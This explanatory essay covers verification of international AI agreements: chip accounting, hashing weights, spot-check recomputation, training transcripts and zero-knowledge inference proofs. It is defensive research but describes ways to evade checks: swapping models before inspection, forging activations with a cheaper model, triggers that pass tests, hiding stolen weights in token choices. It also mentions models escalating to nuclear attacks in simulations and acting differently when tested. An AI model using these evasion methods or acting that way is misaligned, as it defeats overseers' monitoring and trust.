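To check that the list of chips is complete, an inspector can start with the factories. Harack and colleagues point out that one Dutch company, ASML, makes the lithography machines needed for the most advanced chips, and that the Taiwanese company TSMC dominates their manufacture. Sales records from so few suppliers would give the inspector a total to compare with the declarations, although a secret factory would make that total too low. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty with commentary, would gather almost all AI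 chips into monitored facilities. According to its commentary, large data centres should be easy to check because intelligence agencies probably already know where they are. Small groups of chips would be much easier to hide.

### Copying leaves nothing missing

Suppose a model has a trillion weights and stores each one in two bytes. The file is 2 terabytes, or 16 trillion bits. A network link that carries 10 gigabits a second can copy it in about 27 minutes and leave the original unchanged. Slowing the link to 10 megabits a second would make the transfer take more than 18 days, but an employee could still carry the file out on a pocket-sized drive.

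Nuclear accounting detects missing material, so it would not detect the copying of a model. The operator still has the original file, and the accounts balance.

Copying also makes disarmament harder to verify. Inspectors who watch a state destroy a missile can subtract it from the total, but if they watch an operator delete a model, they can't tell whether other copies remain.

Harack and colleagues consider it extremely difficult to show that nobody has copied a piece of data, which is one reason they prefer to regulate chips. The main alternative is to keep the weights at a few guarded sites. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* warns that security that can withstand the most capable states could take many years to develop. Until then, an inspector may be able to confirm that a model is at its declared site, but not that there are no copies elsewhere.

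Inspection creates a risk of copying. Customs officers can X-ray a container and leave the goods with their owner, but a complete image of a model's weights is a copy of them. Under the New START treaty between the United States and Russia, the host could drape a soft cover over the warheads on an opened missile, so that inspectors could count them without seeing their design. A hash similarly hides a model's weights, but inspectors can't use it to count copies, because every copy of a file has the same hash.

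### The same file or the same behaviour

A hash is a much better seal than a steel bolt because it would reveal a change to even one of the 16 trillion bits. But a matching hash shows only that two files are identical, while an evaluator usually wants to know whether two models behave alike.

A toy model with two weights shows the difference. It rates a request on two features, multiplies each rating by a weight, adds the results, and refuses the request if the total is above 1. Its owner makes a compressed copy by rounding both weights to two decimal places. The owner also makes a fine-tuned copy by training the model a little further, which lowers the second weight by 0.1.

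| Version | Weights | Harmless request, rated 0.5 and 0.4 | Dangerous request, rated 1 and 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.6127 and 0.4513 | 0.487, answers | 1.064, refuses |
| Compressed | 0.61 and 0.45 | 0.485, answers | 1.060, refuses |
| Fine-tuned | 0.6127 and 0.3513 | 0.447, answers | 0.964, answers |

Compression alters both weights but leaves both decisions the same, while fine-tuning alters one digit of one weight and makes the model answer a request it used to refuse. The original, compressed and fine-tuned files have unrelated hashes, so an inspector can't tell which change matters by comparing them. Saving the original weights in a different file format would also change the hash without changing the model's behaviour.

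Real models have billions of weights or more, so nobody can work out the effect of a change by hand. Compression can also be harmful. A request that the original toy model only just refuses could fall below 1 after rounding. A compressed copy of a real model may likewise behave almost the same on ordinary requests but differ on a few unusual ones, which could include dangerous ones.

This complicates any rule that a company must deploy "the same model" that evaluators tested. If "the same" means an identical hash, the rule is easy to check and hard to cheat. But companies often compress models to save money, and each compressed version would count as a new model and need new tests. Evaluators might spend much of their time testing changes that make no practical difference.

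If "the same" means behaving in the same way, companies could compress their models freely, but someone would have to choose the test questions and decide how much difference to allow. A company could cheat by training a model to pass every likely test and misbehave only when a user enters a secret phrase. Tests also reveal little about a model's history. Baker and colleagues give the example of a model that is easy to misuse. Its safeguards may have been weak from the start, or someone may have removed them by fine-tuning, and a regulator might respond very differently in each case.

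A more practical rule would accept the tested file and any copy made from it by an approved procedure, such as a specified compression method. The operator would declare the copy's hash. A secure facility trusted by both sides would then repeat the procedure on the tested file and check that the result had the same hash. This check works only if the procedure gives exactly the same result every time, as simple rounding does. Any further training would create a new model, which evaluators would have to test. The rule should also cover the software around the weights, because a company can change a model's answers by removing a filter or adding hidden instructions.

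### Choosing what to check and looking from outside

Customs officers can check a shipment against police records and the importer's past behaviour. Inspectors can look for similar warning signs with chips, such as a buyer with no business history or a server that has passed through several countries. The risk of a workload is much harder to assess, because most of the information comes from the operator and AI inspectors have no long record of detected violations to learn from.

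If an inspector concentrated on the largest workloads, a cheat who knew this would split a large job into small ones. Harack and colleagues argue that random tests of small workloads would be enough to catch a training run divided into a thousand of them. An inspector who tests three in every thousand small workloads has about a 95 per cent chance of picking at least one piece of the run, but would still have to recognise it as part of a larger job.

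An outside observer can estimate a data centre's size but can tell little about what it is doing. Harack and colleagues describe computation as "universal and fungible", meaning that any suitable chip can do a given job and an outsider can't tell which one did it. Training a forbidden model leaves no residue on a chip comparable to the physical traces that nuclear work leaves. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* recounts that IAEA inspectors took samples at three suspected sites in Iran and found man-made uranium particles at all of them.

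An inspector can learn almost nothing about a data centre's workloads by walking through it, but this also makes visits easier for operators to accept. Harack and colleagues think it very unlikely that an inspector would learn a serious secret by looking around, and note that the United States and the Soviet Union accepted inspectors at much more sensitive sites.

Even if the inspector could see what the chips were computing, he would learn only what they were doing during the visit. If storage delivers 10 gigabytes a second, a group of chips can load a different 2-terabyte model in 200 seconds. An operator with that much warning can switch to an approved model before the inspector reaches the room and switch back when he leaves. The IAEA's one-month target for detecting diverted uranium would be far too slow for detecting such a switch.

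Training a leading model still takes months, so the operator would have to hide the work again and again. Instruments that run continuously would make this harder. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) is a non-profit that studies the risks of advanced AI. Its *Summary* (2026) proposes giving inspectors temporary access to samples of a data centre's workloads, so that they could learn which patterns of power use and network traffic correspond to harmless work.

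### Records that inspectors can test

Computers can keep far more detailed records than a shipping company can. Staff might note a container's seal number only when the cargo changes hands. Suppose that once a minute, each of 100,000 chips records a 32-byte hash of the model it is running. A year of these records takes up about 1.7 terabytes, less than one copy of the trillion-weight model. If the operator put the records in a Merkle tree and regularly published the root, it could not alter an old entry without detection.

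The operator could still falsify an entry when making it by recording the hash of an approved model while running a different one. MIRI describes two ways to prevent this. Tamper-resistant chips could record their own activity, or a second computer attached to each chip could monitor it. Both depend on hardware that the operator can't subvert, so part of the problem becomes securing the machines that make the records.

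Inspectors can also check some entries by having a trusted facility run the computation again with the same weights, input and settings to see whether it gets the same result, or nearly the same. Customs has no equivalent, because packing a second container does not show what is in the first. Cryptographic proofs could show that a result is correct without anyone repeating the computation or seeing the weights.

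Harack and colleagues argue that cryptographic claims can be at least as reliable in practice as physical ones, noting that the whole internet depends on cryptography. The internet is good evidence that cryptography can show who sent a message and whether anyone changed it on the way. It is much weaker evidence that operators can be made to give true and complete declarations, because a false message can have a valid signature.

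### Whether AI has a measurable signal

In *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*, Fujimoto and Benz (2026) say that AI lacks the kind of evidence that made earlier treaties work. Past inspectors relied on physical measurements, such as the neutron counts at former SS-20 bases, which trained experts could check against objective standards. Inspectors have no similar way to detect that an AI model will cause harm. Researchers are trying to work out how a model's weights produce its behaviour, but Fujimoto and Benz think their methods are not mature enough to provide evidence that all experts would accept.

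Inspectors can run a model and watch what it does, but they may miss rare behaviour. Fujimoto and Benz describe a 2024 experiment by Rivera and colleagues, who put five language models in charge of imaginary countries. All five models escalated conflicts, sometimes suddenly, and most occasionally chose violent or nuclear attacks. The models are now old, and their choices in a simulation may not predict how a military system would behave. Still, the experiment illustrates how hard it is to test for rare events. An inspector who watches a few hundred runs would very probably miss a catastrophe that happens once in 10,000 runs.

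A model may also behave differently during testing. Help Net Security's *Proving what a military AI model will do is the real problem*, a news article about the paper, compares this to malware that stays inactive in a researcher's test environment and attacks only when it reaches a real target.

People more optimistic about verification reply that advanced AI has a large physical footprint. Harack and colleagues contrast advanced AI with cyber weapons, which someone might develop on a few hundred dollars' worth of ordinary equipment. They estimated in 2025 that even a moderately important AI system cost at least tens to hundreds of millions of dollars to train. MIRI adds that large-scale training needs very fast connections between groups of chips, so limiting the speed of these connections could help enforce a limit on training.

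I think the optimists are right about rules that limit the amount of computation, but the sceptics are right about rules that limit what a model can do. The size of a data centre limits how much training its operator can do there. But two models trained on the same chips for the same length of time can look identical from outside, even if one is harmless and the other can help design a weapon. Harack and colleagues accept part of the sceptics' case, since they expect detailed rules on AI in weapons to be only partly verifiable even after five years of serious effort.

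Computation is also a less stable measure of danger than nuclear material. Researchers keep finding more efficient methods, so the computation needed for a given AI ability falls each year, while the plutonium needed for a bomb does not. Chips are becoming more powerful and more common too. Baker and colleagues therefore doubt that states can enforce a fixed limit on computation indefinitely. They suggest using verification to watch the most advanced models, so that governments can prepare defences before the same abilities become widely available.

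A model also needs much less hardware once training is finished. The trillion-weight model would fit in the memory of 11 chips with 192 gigabytes each, although running it would need some extra memory. Two servers could hold that many chips. Two servers could not handle millions of customers, but Baker and colleagues acknowledge that a leading model might be dangerous even when its owner runs it on a small scale.

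## Experiments that repeat a sample of the computation

Inspectors can check an operator's records by having a trusted machine repeat the computation. Repeating everything would roughly double the computing bill, so researchers have tried repeating only a small random sample.

### How a spot check works

*Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues, 2025) describes such a system for servers that answer customers' questions. The system logs every question and answer, along with the model version, the code version, and the seed, a number from which the computer derives its random choices. A separate server picks some logged answers at random and generates them again. A security team investigates any large differences.

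In this design, a company guards against an intruder who has taken over some of its servers, so it can own and trust the checking server. An outside inspector who distrusts the company needs a stricter procedure, like the one for sampling network traffic. The company first commits to the weights and to a log of inputs, outputs and seeds, and in some schemes to intermediate results. The inspector then picks log entries at random, and a machine that both sides trust repeats the computation for those entries and reports to the inspector only whether the results match.

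The machine can also compare the hash of the weights with the one evaluators recorded, which links its answer to the model they tested. But it has access to the operator's secrets, so the two sides face the same dispute over who should build it as with an information barrier for warheads.

Rinberg and colleagues also assume that nobody can alter the log, that an attacker can't predict which entries the server will pick, and that no answer leaves the data centre without a logged question. Their experiments did not test these assumptions. According to *AViD Workshop 2026*, researchers were still discussing in May 2026 how to log inputs and outputs securely and completely.

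### What a check costs

Repeating 1 per cent of inference can add less than 1 per cent to the operator's computing. A model writes its answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and the chips have to read the weights from memory again for each one. The checking machine already has the whole answer, so it can process all the tokens together. Rinberg and colleagues report that this is typically 3 to 10 times faster. If it is five times faster, repeating 1 per cent of the work adds only 0.2 per cent.

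A 1 per cent sample of a busy service is large. The inspector would check 100,000 out of 10 million answers a day. If one answer in a thousand came from an undeclared model, the sample would include about 100 such answers.

### Transcripts of training

Repeating a whole training run could take months, and starting in the middle is difficult because each step adjusts the weights left by the previous one. A training transcript lets an inspector repeat only part of the run. It contains the starting weights, the training examples in the order of use, the code, the settings, the seeds, and copies of the weights saved at intervals (checkpoints). The inspector picks two neighbouring checkpoints, repeats the declared steps from the first, and compares the result with the second. If the checkpoints divide a run into 1,000 segments, repeating ten takes about 1 per cent of the original computation.

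Hengrui Jia and colleagues introduced this approach in *Proof-of-Learning* (2021) so that a model's owner could prove they had trained it. Their verifier re-ran the training segments in which the weights had changed most, because those were where a cheater was most likely to have swapped in different weights without doing the training.

Yonadav Shavit adapted the idea to international agreements in *What Does It Take to Catch a Chinchilla?* (2023). In his scheme, AI chips occasionally log a short code computed from the weights they hold. Inspectors collect the logs from a sample of chips, and the owner has to produce a training transcript that accounts for each logged code. *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (2023), by Dami Choi, Shavit and David Duvenaud, proposed "proof-of-training-data", which checks whether the declared examples produced the weights. One of its tests relies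 on memorisation, since a model tends to do unusually well on examples it has just seen.

Later papers showed that cheats could forge transcripts that some of the early schemes accepted.

### Re-running one block at a time

A more recent design is for customers who pay a company to fine-tune a proprietary model on their data but never see the weights. The company could skip some of the training or tamper with the result. A trusted execution environment, which isolates code and data from the machine's owner, could repeat the training without revealing the weights, but it usually has too little memory for a large model.

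Jin, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Trusting What You Cannot See*, deal with this by dividing the training into blocks. A model is a stack of layers, and one block might cover four neighbouring layers during eight successive training steps. Each layer passes numbers called activations to the next, and training also sends correction signals, called gradients, back through the layers.

The company records only the data that enters and leaves each block: the activations and gradients passing between groups of layers, and the weights and related training data at the start and end of each group of steps. It sends the customer hashes of these records, and the customer later chooses a block to check. The trusted environment checks that block's records against the hashes, repeats the calculation and compares the results, allowing for small rounding differences. Since one block's output is the next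 block's input, the two share a single hash, and a company that falsifies the output also has to account for it as the next block's input.

The researchers tested the system on several open models. The table gives two results for blocks of this size and 2,048 training examples.

| Model | Training without records | Training with records | Stored records | Time to check one block |
|---|---|---|---|---|
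| Qwen3-14B | 115 seconds | 135 seconds | 206 GB | 78 seconds |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 63 seconds | 76 seconds | 146 GB | 48 seconds |

Keeping records slowed training by about a fifth. By comparison, training even a much smaller image model entirely inside a trusted environment took about 31 times as long as normal.

The Llama training run took a minute, but checking all 128 of its blocks one after another would take about 1.7 hours. Checking just 1 per cent of them would take the trusted environment about as long as the original training. The 1 per cent rule applies only if the trusted machine is as fast as the operator's. In this design it is an ordinary processor, so the checks don't occupy scarce AI chips, and several machines can share them. Storage may be a bigger obstacle for long runs. At the rate in the table, a million training examples would need about 70 terabytes of records for the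 Llama model.

Jin and colleagues calculated the chance of catching different kinds of cheating in the Llama run.

| What the company does | Blocks checked | Detection probability |
|---|---|---|
| Skips half of the training steps | 5%, at random | 99% |
| Skips a quarter of the steps | 5%, at random | 87% |
| Replaces 10% of the examples with harmful ones | 20%, at random | 36% |
| Replaces 10% of the examples with harmful ones | 10%, only where data enters | 98% |
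| Alters 10% of the weights at one step | 50%, at random | 50% |

The last cheat can fit inside a single block, so a customer who checks half the blocks has an even chance of finding it. Harmful examples are easier to catch because they have to enter through the first group of layers, which covers 16 of the 128 blocks. A customer who checks 10 per cent of all blocks can therefore check most of that group, but has to keep this plan secret. Jin and colleagues warn that a company could learn a customer's habits from checks made during training, so they prefer to choose the blocks after the company has submitted all its hashes.

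A cheat could also exploit the allowance for rounding. The researchers searched for the smallest changes to a model's activations that would alter its output, then compared them with honest rounding differences. In bfloat16, a 16-bit number format commonly used for large models, the two were often about the same size, so no threshold could reliably separate them. Using 32-bit numbers made the rounding differences 1,000 to 10,000 times smaller, which was enough to tell the two apart. The researchers therefore treat 32 bits as the minimum for checking inference, which would require more memory and time from operators who now use shorter numbers. A cheat would also have to work out the change while the customer waited for an answer, which makes the attack difficult but does not rule it out. For checks on training, 16 bits were enough, because harmful changes to the weights were far larger than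 the rounding differences.

### Why the same model gives different answers

Rounding differences arise because computers keep only a limited number of digits, so the order in which they add numbers can change the result. Suppose a computer keeps three digits and has to add 100, 0.4 and 0.4. If it starts with 100 + 0.4, it rounds 100.4 to 100, and adding the second 0.4 gives 100 again. If it starts with 0.4 + 0.4, it gets 0.8, and adding 100 gives 100.8, which rounds to 101.

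AI chips split long sums into parts and add the parts together. The split depends on the type of chip, the software, how many chips share the model, and how many customers' requests they are processing at once. Different splits give slightly different results. Sometimes two possible next tokens have almost equal scores, and this small difference determines which one is chosen. The rest of the answer may then differ too.

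Some models have another source of variation because they send each token to only a few of their many smaller networks, called experts. Each expert can handle a limited number of tokens at a time, so other customers' requests may affect which experts a token reaches.

*DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) cites a test in which researchers gave the model Qwen3-235B the same input 1,000 times, with random choices switched off, and got 80 different answers. An operator can remove much of this noise by using one type of chip and software that always adds numbers in the same order. The inspector could then demand an exact match. But many operators use several types of chip and their own software, so inspectors will probably have to tolerate some noise.

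### Telling noise from a swapped model

DiFR measures how far each token in an answer is from the one the checking machine would have chosen. The model gives every possible next token a score. The operator's software adds a random number to each score and picks the token with the highest total. The checking machine has the seed used to generate the random numbers, so it can reproduce them.

| Possible next token | Model's score | Random number | Total |
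|---|---|---|---|
| cat | 4.10 | 0.75 | 4.85 |
| dog | 4.60 | 0.23 | 4.83 |
| car | 3.20 | 0.10 | 3.30 |

The checking machine picks "cat". If the operator's answer has "dog", the gap is only 0.02, which rounding could easily explain. If it has "car", the gap is 1.55, which suggests that something else differed. The method caps extreme gaps and averages all the gaps over many tokens. It scores each token as a continuation of the operator's own text, so one early difference doesn't invalidate the rest of the comparison.

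Karvonen and colleagues tested three models with 8 to 30 billion weights, using 2,000 prompts and answers of up to 512 tokens. They ran each model honestly on different set-ups, then introduced faults. In honest runs, more than 98 per cent of tokens matched exactly.

The table shows how well the method separated faulty runs from honest ones for Qwen3-30B-A3B, the hardest of the three models. A score of 1 is perfect and 0.5 is no better than guessing. The scores cover only thresholds that would falsely flag at most 1 per cent of honest samples.

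| Tokens checked | Weights compressed to 4 bits | Working memory compressed to 8 bits | Slightly more random answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.79 | 0.54 | 0.50 |
| 300 | 0.98 | 0.59 | 0.50 |
| 1,000 | 1.00 | 0.72 | 0.50 |
| 3,000 | 1.00 | 0.93 | 0.50 |
| 10,000 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.50 |

The paper's main claim is that 300 tokens are enough to detect 4-bit compression almost perfectly, using a measure that averages over all false-alarm rates. An inspector who needs a false-alarm rate of at most 1 per cent needs closer to 1,000 tokens, which is still only a few answers.

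The last column shows a clear failure to detect that the operator had raised the "temperature", a setting that controls how random the answers are, from 1.0 to 1.1. The honest runs came from two types of chip, and the variation between the chips hid the change. When the operator and the checking machine used the same type of chip and software, a few thousand tokens were enough to reveal the change.

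A simpler test measures how unlikely the tokens are, on average, under the model. It detected the change in temperature, but it is easy to evade. Karvonen and colleagues adjusted the temperature of a compressed model until its average matched the original's, and the simpler test then did little better than guessing. DiFR still detected the compression. Running both tests takes little more computation than running one.

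The inspector and the operator also have to agree on what counts as honest. For Qwen3-30B-A3B, one widely used software package produced differences as large as those from compressing the working memory to 8 bits. The researchers left that package out of their main comparison. An operator who uses it in good faith would have to declare it in advance or risk failing the check.

Operators can also benefit from such checks. Anthropic disclosed in 2025 that a fault in its inference service had gone unnoticed for weeks. The fault stopped the model from choosing the most likely tokens and sometimes put Thai or Chinese characters in answers to English questions. Regular comparison with a reference copy might well have caught it sooner.

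### Fingerprints of intermediate results

Comparing tokens is a coarse check, because a compressed model usually picks the same ones as the original. Activations differ slightly even when the tokens match, so comparing activations requires far fewer tokens. But activations take up a lot of storage. *TOPLOC* (Ong, Di Ferrante and colleagues, 2025) calculates that keeping just the last layer's activations for 100,000 long queries to a model with 70 billion weights would take 6.7 terabytes.

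TOPLOC keeps only the 128 largest activations from every 32 tokens, because large values are less sensitive to rounding than small ones, and packs them into 258 bytes. The checking machine repeats the calculation and counts how many of the 128 values have a different exponent, the part of a stored number that gives its rough size. In tests with three models on different chips and software, honest runs had at most 28 mismatches. Using a different model caused at least 125, and adding a hidden instruction to the prompt caused at least 67. A threshold of 38 gave no false alarms and no misses. The chip comparisons used 400 prompts, so they can't rule out a false-alarm rate of a few in a thousand.

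Smaller changes are harder to detect. Ong and colleagues say the method may not reliably distinguish 8-bit from 16-bit calculation unless both sides use the same hardware. They also say slight fine-tuning is much harder to catch than a different model. Karvonen and colleagues propose a more compact fingerprint that detected 4-bit compression almost perfectly from two tokens.

Neither fingerprint shows that the declared model wrote the answer. An operator could have a cheap model write it, then run the declared model over the finished text to produce matching activations. Ong and colleagues acknowledge that TOPLOC can't detect this. The operator could save money this way, because reading a finished answer is several times cheaper than writing one. This weakens Karvonen and colleagues' argument that the cheat defeats its own purpose because the operator still has to run the expensive model.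 Combining fingerprints with a seed-based check on the tokens would make the cheat much harder.

*INTELLECT-2* (2025) describes a training project that used TOPLOC to check answers generated on untrusted participants' computers. Validators paid for valid batches and penalised invalid ones. Participants didn't know which batches the validators would check, so they had a reason to do all of them properly. The project is good evidence that the method is practical, although it can't show how many cheats went undetected.

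### Weights hidden in ordinary answers

Recomputation can also make it harder to steal model weights through the model's answers. An intruder who controls an inference server could hide the weights in the word choices of answers to customers. Whenever two tokens would both look natural, the intruder picks one to send a 0 or the other to send a 1. An accomplice posing as a customer collects the answers and decodes them.

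A check with a known seed leaves an intruder few choices of token. Rinberg and colleagues found that rounding made the next token uncertain at only about 2 per cent of positions. If each of those positions allows two tokens, the intruder can send about one bit every 50 tokens. With a free choice among 130,000 tokens, the intruder could send about 17 bits per token.

The researchers tested their detector on four models with 3 to 30 billion weights, using 500 prompts and answers of up to 500 tokens. For the largest model, they estimate that an intruder who avoided detection could send out less than 0.5 per cent of the data they could otherwise send. In their example, stealing a 1-terabyte model would take more than 200 days instead of about one.

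The false-alarm rate is less clear. The abstract gives it as below 0.01, or 1 per cent, while the main text gives 0.01 per cent. The detector's design suggests that the rate applies to single tokens. If so, a rate of 1 per cent would produce at least one false alarm in more than 99 per cent of honest 500-token answers, compared with about 5 per cent of them at a rate of 0.01 per cent.

A patient intruder might keep every answer within the normal range of noise. To detect this, Ortega-Fernandez, Kowalczyk and Warr (2026), in *Anytime-valid detection of LLM weight exfiltration*, add up weak evidence across many answers. Their method limits the chance of ever raising a false alarm, however long monitoring lasts, if the honest traffic used to set it up resembles later traffic. They tested it on four models, including against an intruder who altered only tokens that were nearly tied.

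These methods cover only theft through the model's answers.

### Tests that use only questions and answers

All these checks require the weights. If a model's developer has published them, customers can download a copy and repeat the computation themselves. In November 2025, Karvonen and colleagues did this for five companies that sold access to Llama 3.1 8B. They sent each one 2,000 prompts with random sampling turned off, so they didn't need the seeds, and checked about 500,000 tokens per company.

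Groq's answers were close to those of the uncompressed model, and SiliconFlow's matched the 8-bit version it advertised. Answers from Hyperbolic, Cerebras and DeepInfra differed more. But Cerebras and DeepInfra used an older conversation format with older built-in instructions, which probably explains much of the difference. A mismatch is therefore a reason to ask questions, but it doesn't prove that a company is using a cheaper model. A match isn't conclusive either, because a dishonest company could easily recognise requests with random choices switched off and use the full model only for those.

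Customers can also compare answers statistically, without repeating the calculation behind any one answer. Karvonen and colleagues describe two such tests. A method by Irena Gao, Percy Liang and Carlos Guestrin collects answers to the same prompts from the service and from a trusted copy of the model, then measures whether the two sets differ by more than chance would explain. It needs no access to the service's internals.

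Xiaoyuan Zhu and colleagues' method typically generates 100 answers to each prompt with a trusted copy of the model, then ranks the service's answer among them by how likely the model was to produce each one. If the service runs the same model, its answers should be spread evenly through the rankings. Over 500 prompts, about 50 should fall in the lowest tenth, and 90 would be very unlikely to fall there by chance.

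Statistical tests can expose a substantially different model, but they are less reliable at detecting small changes. Zhu and colleagues reported that their test could not reliably distinguish 8-bit compressed models from the originals, whereas DiFR can do so within a few thousand tokens. Because many different answers can have the right statistics, these tests also leave more room for cheating than a check with a known seed does. They also need a trusted copy of the model for comparison. With a closed model, evaluators would have to save answers while testing it, or ask the developer to generate them.

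### Work that nobody declared

Repeating logged computations can show that the log is correct, but not that it is complete. Rinberg and colleagues' rule that every outgoing answer must have a logged question would make it harder to serve a secret model to outside customers, but it would not expose a training run whose results stay inside the building. Shavit's scheme takes its sample from the chips instead of from the operator's list. A secret training run would leave snapshots on the chips that ran it, and the owner would have to explain them. This works only if the owner cannot disable the logging and the inspector knows where the chips are.

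## Experiments that prove a computation without repeating it

A machine that repeats part of an operator's computation needs the operator's weights, so the operator and the inspector have to agree on a machine they both trust. They don't need such a machine if the operator sends a zero-knowledge proof with the answer. The inspector can then confirm on an ordinary computer that the answer came from the committed weights, without seeing them or running the model.

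For years, such proofs took far too long to produce for large language models. In November 2026, Anthropic released FlashProve, a prototype that produces them for a model with 400 billion weights. Producing a proof still takes far more computing than repeating the calculation, and the calculation it proves differs slightly from the one an ordinary AI service performs.

### From a model to a proof

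The operator first commits to the weights, once for each model. *Sable* (Solberg, 2026) describes a proof system that first expands the weights with a Reed–Solomon error-correcting code. The coded data is twice as long as the original, and changing a single weight changes at least half of it. Checking one random entry therefore misses the change at most half the time, and 100 random checks all miss it with a probability of at most 1 in 2¹⁰⁰. With a plain Merkle tree of the original weights, an inspector who samples a few hundred entries would have almost no chance of noticing one altered weight among billions.

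The operator also has to convert the model to whole-number arithmetic. A proof needs a calculation with exactly one right answer, which ordinary inference lacks because of rounding differences. The operator rounds each weight to a whole number of small units, so 0.6127 might become 61 hundredths. For harder steps, such as exponentials, the operator uses tables of inputs and outputs and proves that every pair used is in the table.

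Proof systems do this arithmetic modulo a fixed prime, which means that numbers start again from zero when they reach it. If the prime is 13, 5 + 10 gives 2, so a cheat could pass off 2 as the ordinary sum. Solberg's prime is about 2.1 billion, which a large model's sums could easily exceed, so his system also proves that the intermediate numbers stay within limits that prevent them from wrapping around.

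Finally, the operator runs the whole-number model and proves that each layer's output follows from its input. *NanoZK* (2026) uses a separate proof for each layer and a hash of the numbers passed between neighbouring layers. Many machines can work on the proofs at once, but the inspector has to check every layer, since one false layer can change the answer. Solberg's system starts from the answer and works back to the question, using a method called sum-check.

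### Checking a matrix product with a few numbers

Most of a language model's computation is multiplying matrices, which are tables of numbers. Suppose A holds the numbers entering the model's last layer, B holds that layer's weights, and the operator claims their product is C.

| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| First row | 1, 2 | 5, 6 | 19, 22 |
| Second row | 3, 4 | 7, 8 | 43, 50 |

Each entry in C combines a row of A with a column of B. For example, the 50 is 3 × 6 + 4 × 8.

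The inspector has C but not A or B. He first reduces C to a single number, using two random numbers, say 3 and 2. He uses the 3 to combine the rows, multiplying the first by 1 − 3 = −2 and the second by 3, then adding them to get 91 and 106. He uses the 2 to combine those two results in the same way, which gives (1 − 2) × 91 + 2 × 106 = 121.

The operator blends the rows of A with the same 3, which gives 7 and 8, and the columns of B with the same 2, which gives 7 and 9. If C is correct, 7 × 7 + 8 × 9 must equal 121, and it does. To show this without listing all the pairs, he draws a straight line through each set of numbers. The line 7 + x equals 7 when x is 0 and 8 when x is 1, while 7 + 2x equals 7 and 9. He multiplies the two lines and sends the inspector the result:

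(7 + x)(7 + 2x) = 49 + 21x + 2x²

The inspector checks that the formula's values at 0 and 1, which are 49 and 72, add up to 121. He then picks another random number, say 5, where the formula gives 204. The operator supplies the values of the two lines at 5, which are 12 and 17. Since 12 × 17 = 204, the inspector accepts.

The operator can't invent the 12 and the 17. The 17 is a blend of weights, so he has to prove that it matches his commitment. The 12 is a blend of the previous layer's outputs, so it becomes the starting number for the same check on that layer, just as 121 was for this layer. The two sides work back through the layers until they reach the customer's question, which the inspector already has.

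Suppose the operator had changed the 50 in C to 51. The inspector's blend would then be 127, so the operator would need a formula whose values at 0 and 1 add up to that. He could send 52 + 21x + 2x², but this gives 207 at 5, which doesn't match 12 × 17 = 204. Two different formulas of this type agree for at most two values of x. Solberg's system picks x from about 2¹²⁴ possibilities, so there is almost no chance that it picks a value where a false formula agrees with the true one.

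For large matrices, checking the product takes far less computation than calculating it. Multiplying two 4,096 × 4,096 matrices takes about 69 billion multiplications, but the check needs only 12 rounds because each round halves the number of pairs left to add. The operator can derive the random numbers from hashes, as in Fiat and Shamir's method, and send the whole exchange as one proof.

Numbers such as 12 and 17 reveal a little about the weights unless the operator masks them with random values. Solberg's system does not mask them, and he calculates that about 19,000 proofs would reveal the weights. He therefore recommends it only for models whose weights are already public.

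### How much faster proofs have become

Sun and colleagues' zkLLM, the leading system in 2024, took 803 seconds to prove one pass of a model with 13 billion weights over 2,048 tokens. *Privacy-Preserving Mechanisms Enable Cheap Verifiable Inference of LLMs* (Pal, Zahran and colleagues, 2026) describes the best proofs of that generation as thousands of times slower than ordinary inference.

*DeepProve* (Gailly, Hishon-Rezaizadeh and colleagues, 2026) proves every token of a model's answer, whereas earlier systems proved a single token or a few components of the model. It proves the finished text once, instead of proving the growing text again for each token. *DeepProve* reports a speed 20 to 60 times that of earlier work on GPT-2 and Gemma 3. With several machines sharing the work, it reached 1,855 tokens a minute.

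Attestable, a start-up, announced much higher speeds in August 2026, along with $20 million of funding. In its launch post, the company claimed to have solved a problem that people considered impossible. *Zero-knowledge proofs over inference*, a review of the launch by the IT company noze, points out that Attestable calls the same results "alpha" in its technical post and limits inputs to 16,000 tokens. Attestable has not named its proof system or published the analysis behind its security claims, so nobody outside the company can currently confirm the speed or the security.

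| System | Model | Tokens proved per second | Proof size | Time to check | Overhead | Who reports it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| zkLLM (2024) | Llama 2 13B | 2.6 | 183 kB (7B version) | 2.4 s (7B version) | thousands of times | Solberg; Anchuri and colleagues; Pal and colleagues |
| DeepProve (2026) | GPT-2; Gemma 3 | 2.9; 1.4 | – | 1–3.7 s | – | its developers |
| Attestable (August 2026) | Gemma 4 31B | 53–77 | 4.4–7.9 MiB | 0.16–0.65 s | not published | the company |
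| FlashProve (November 2026) | Llama 4 Maverick | 110 | 19 MB | 17 s | 70–95 times | Anthropic |
| Sable (November 2026) | Qwen2.5-32B | 41–65 | 135–346 MiB | 19–40 s | 41–50 times | Solberg |

The table's rows are not directly comparable. Gemma 4 31B has 31 billion weights, for example, while the small version of GPT-2 has 124 million. Only some of the systems hide the weights, and each team chose its own hardware and measure of overhead. Solberg divides the proving time by the number of tokens and by the number of weights each token uses. By this measure, zkLLM takes 30 trillionths of a second, FlashProve takes 0.56 trillionths, and his own system takes 0.48 to 0.75 trillionths for the model in the table. Proofs have therefore become roughly 50 times faster in two years, partly because of newer chips.

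### FlashProve

Anthropic's Frontier Red Team built FlashProve with collaborators at EPFL, MIT and StarkWare, according to Help Net Security's *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models*. They tested it on Llama 4 Maverick, an open-weight Meta model that a third party had compressed to 4 bits per weight. Maverick is divided into experts, so each token uses only about 16 billion of the 400 billion weights. The proof only has to cover the calculations that took place, which makes such a large model manageable.

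Committing to the weights takes about 39 minutes and produces a 6.5 MB file for customers to download. The operator then proves requests in batches. One H100, a widely used AI chip, can prove 24 requests of 1,024 tokens in 223 seconds, or about nine seconds each. The customer can check a proof without an AI chip, in 17 seconds with 24 processor threads or 21 seconds with one. One commitment covers about 16 million requests, after which the operator has to make a new one to keep the weights hidden.

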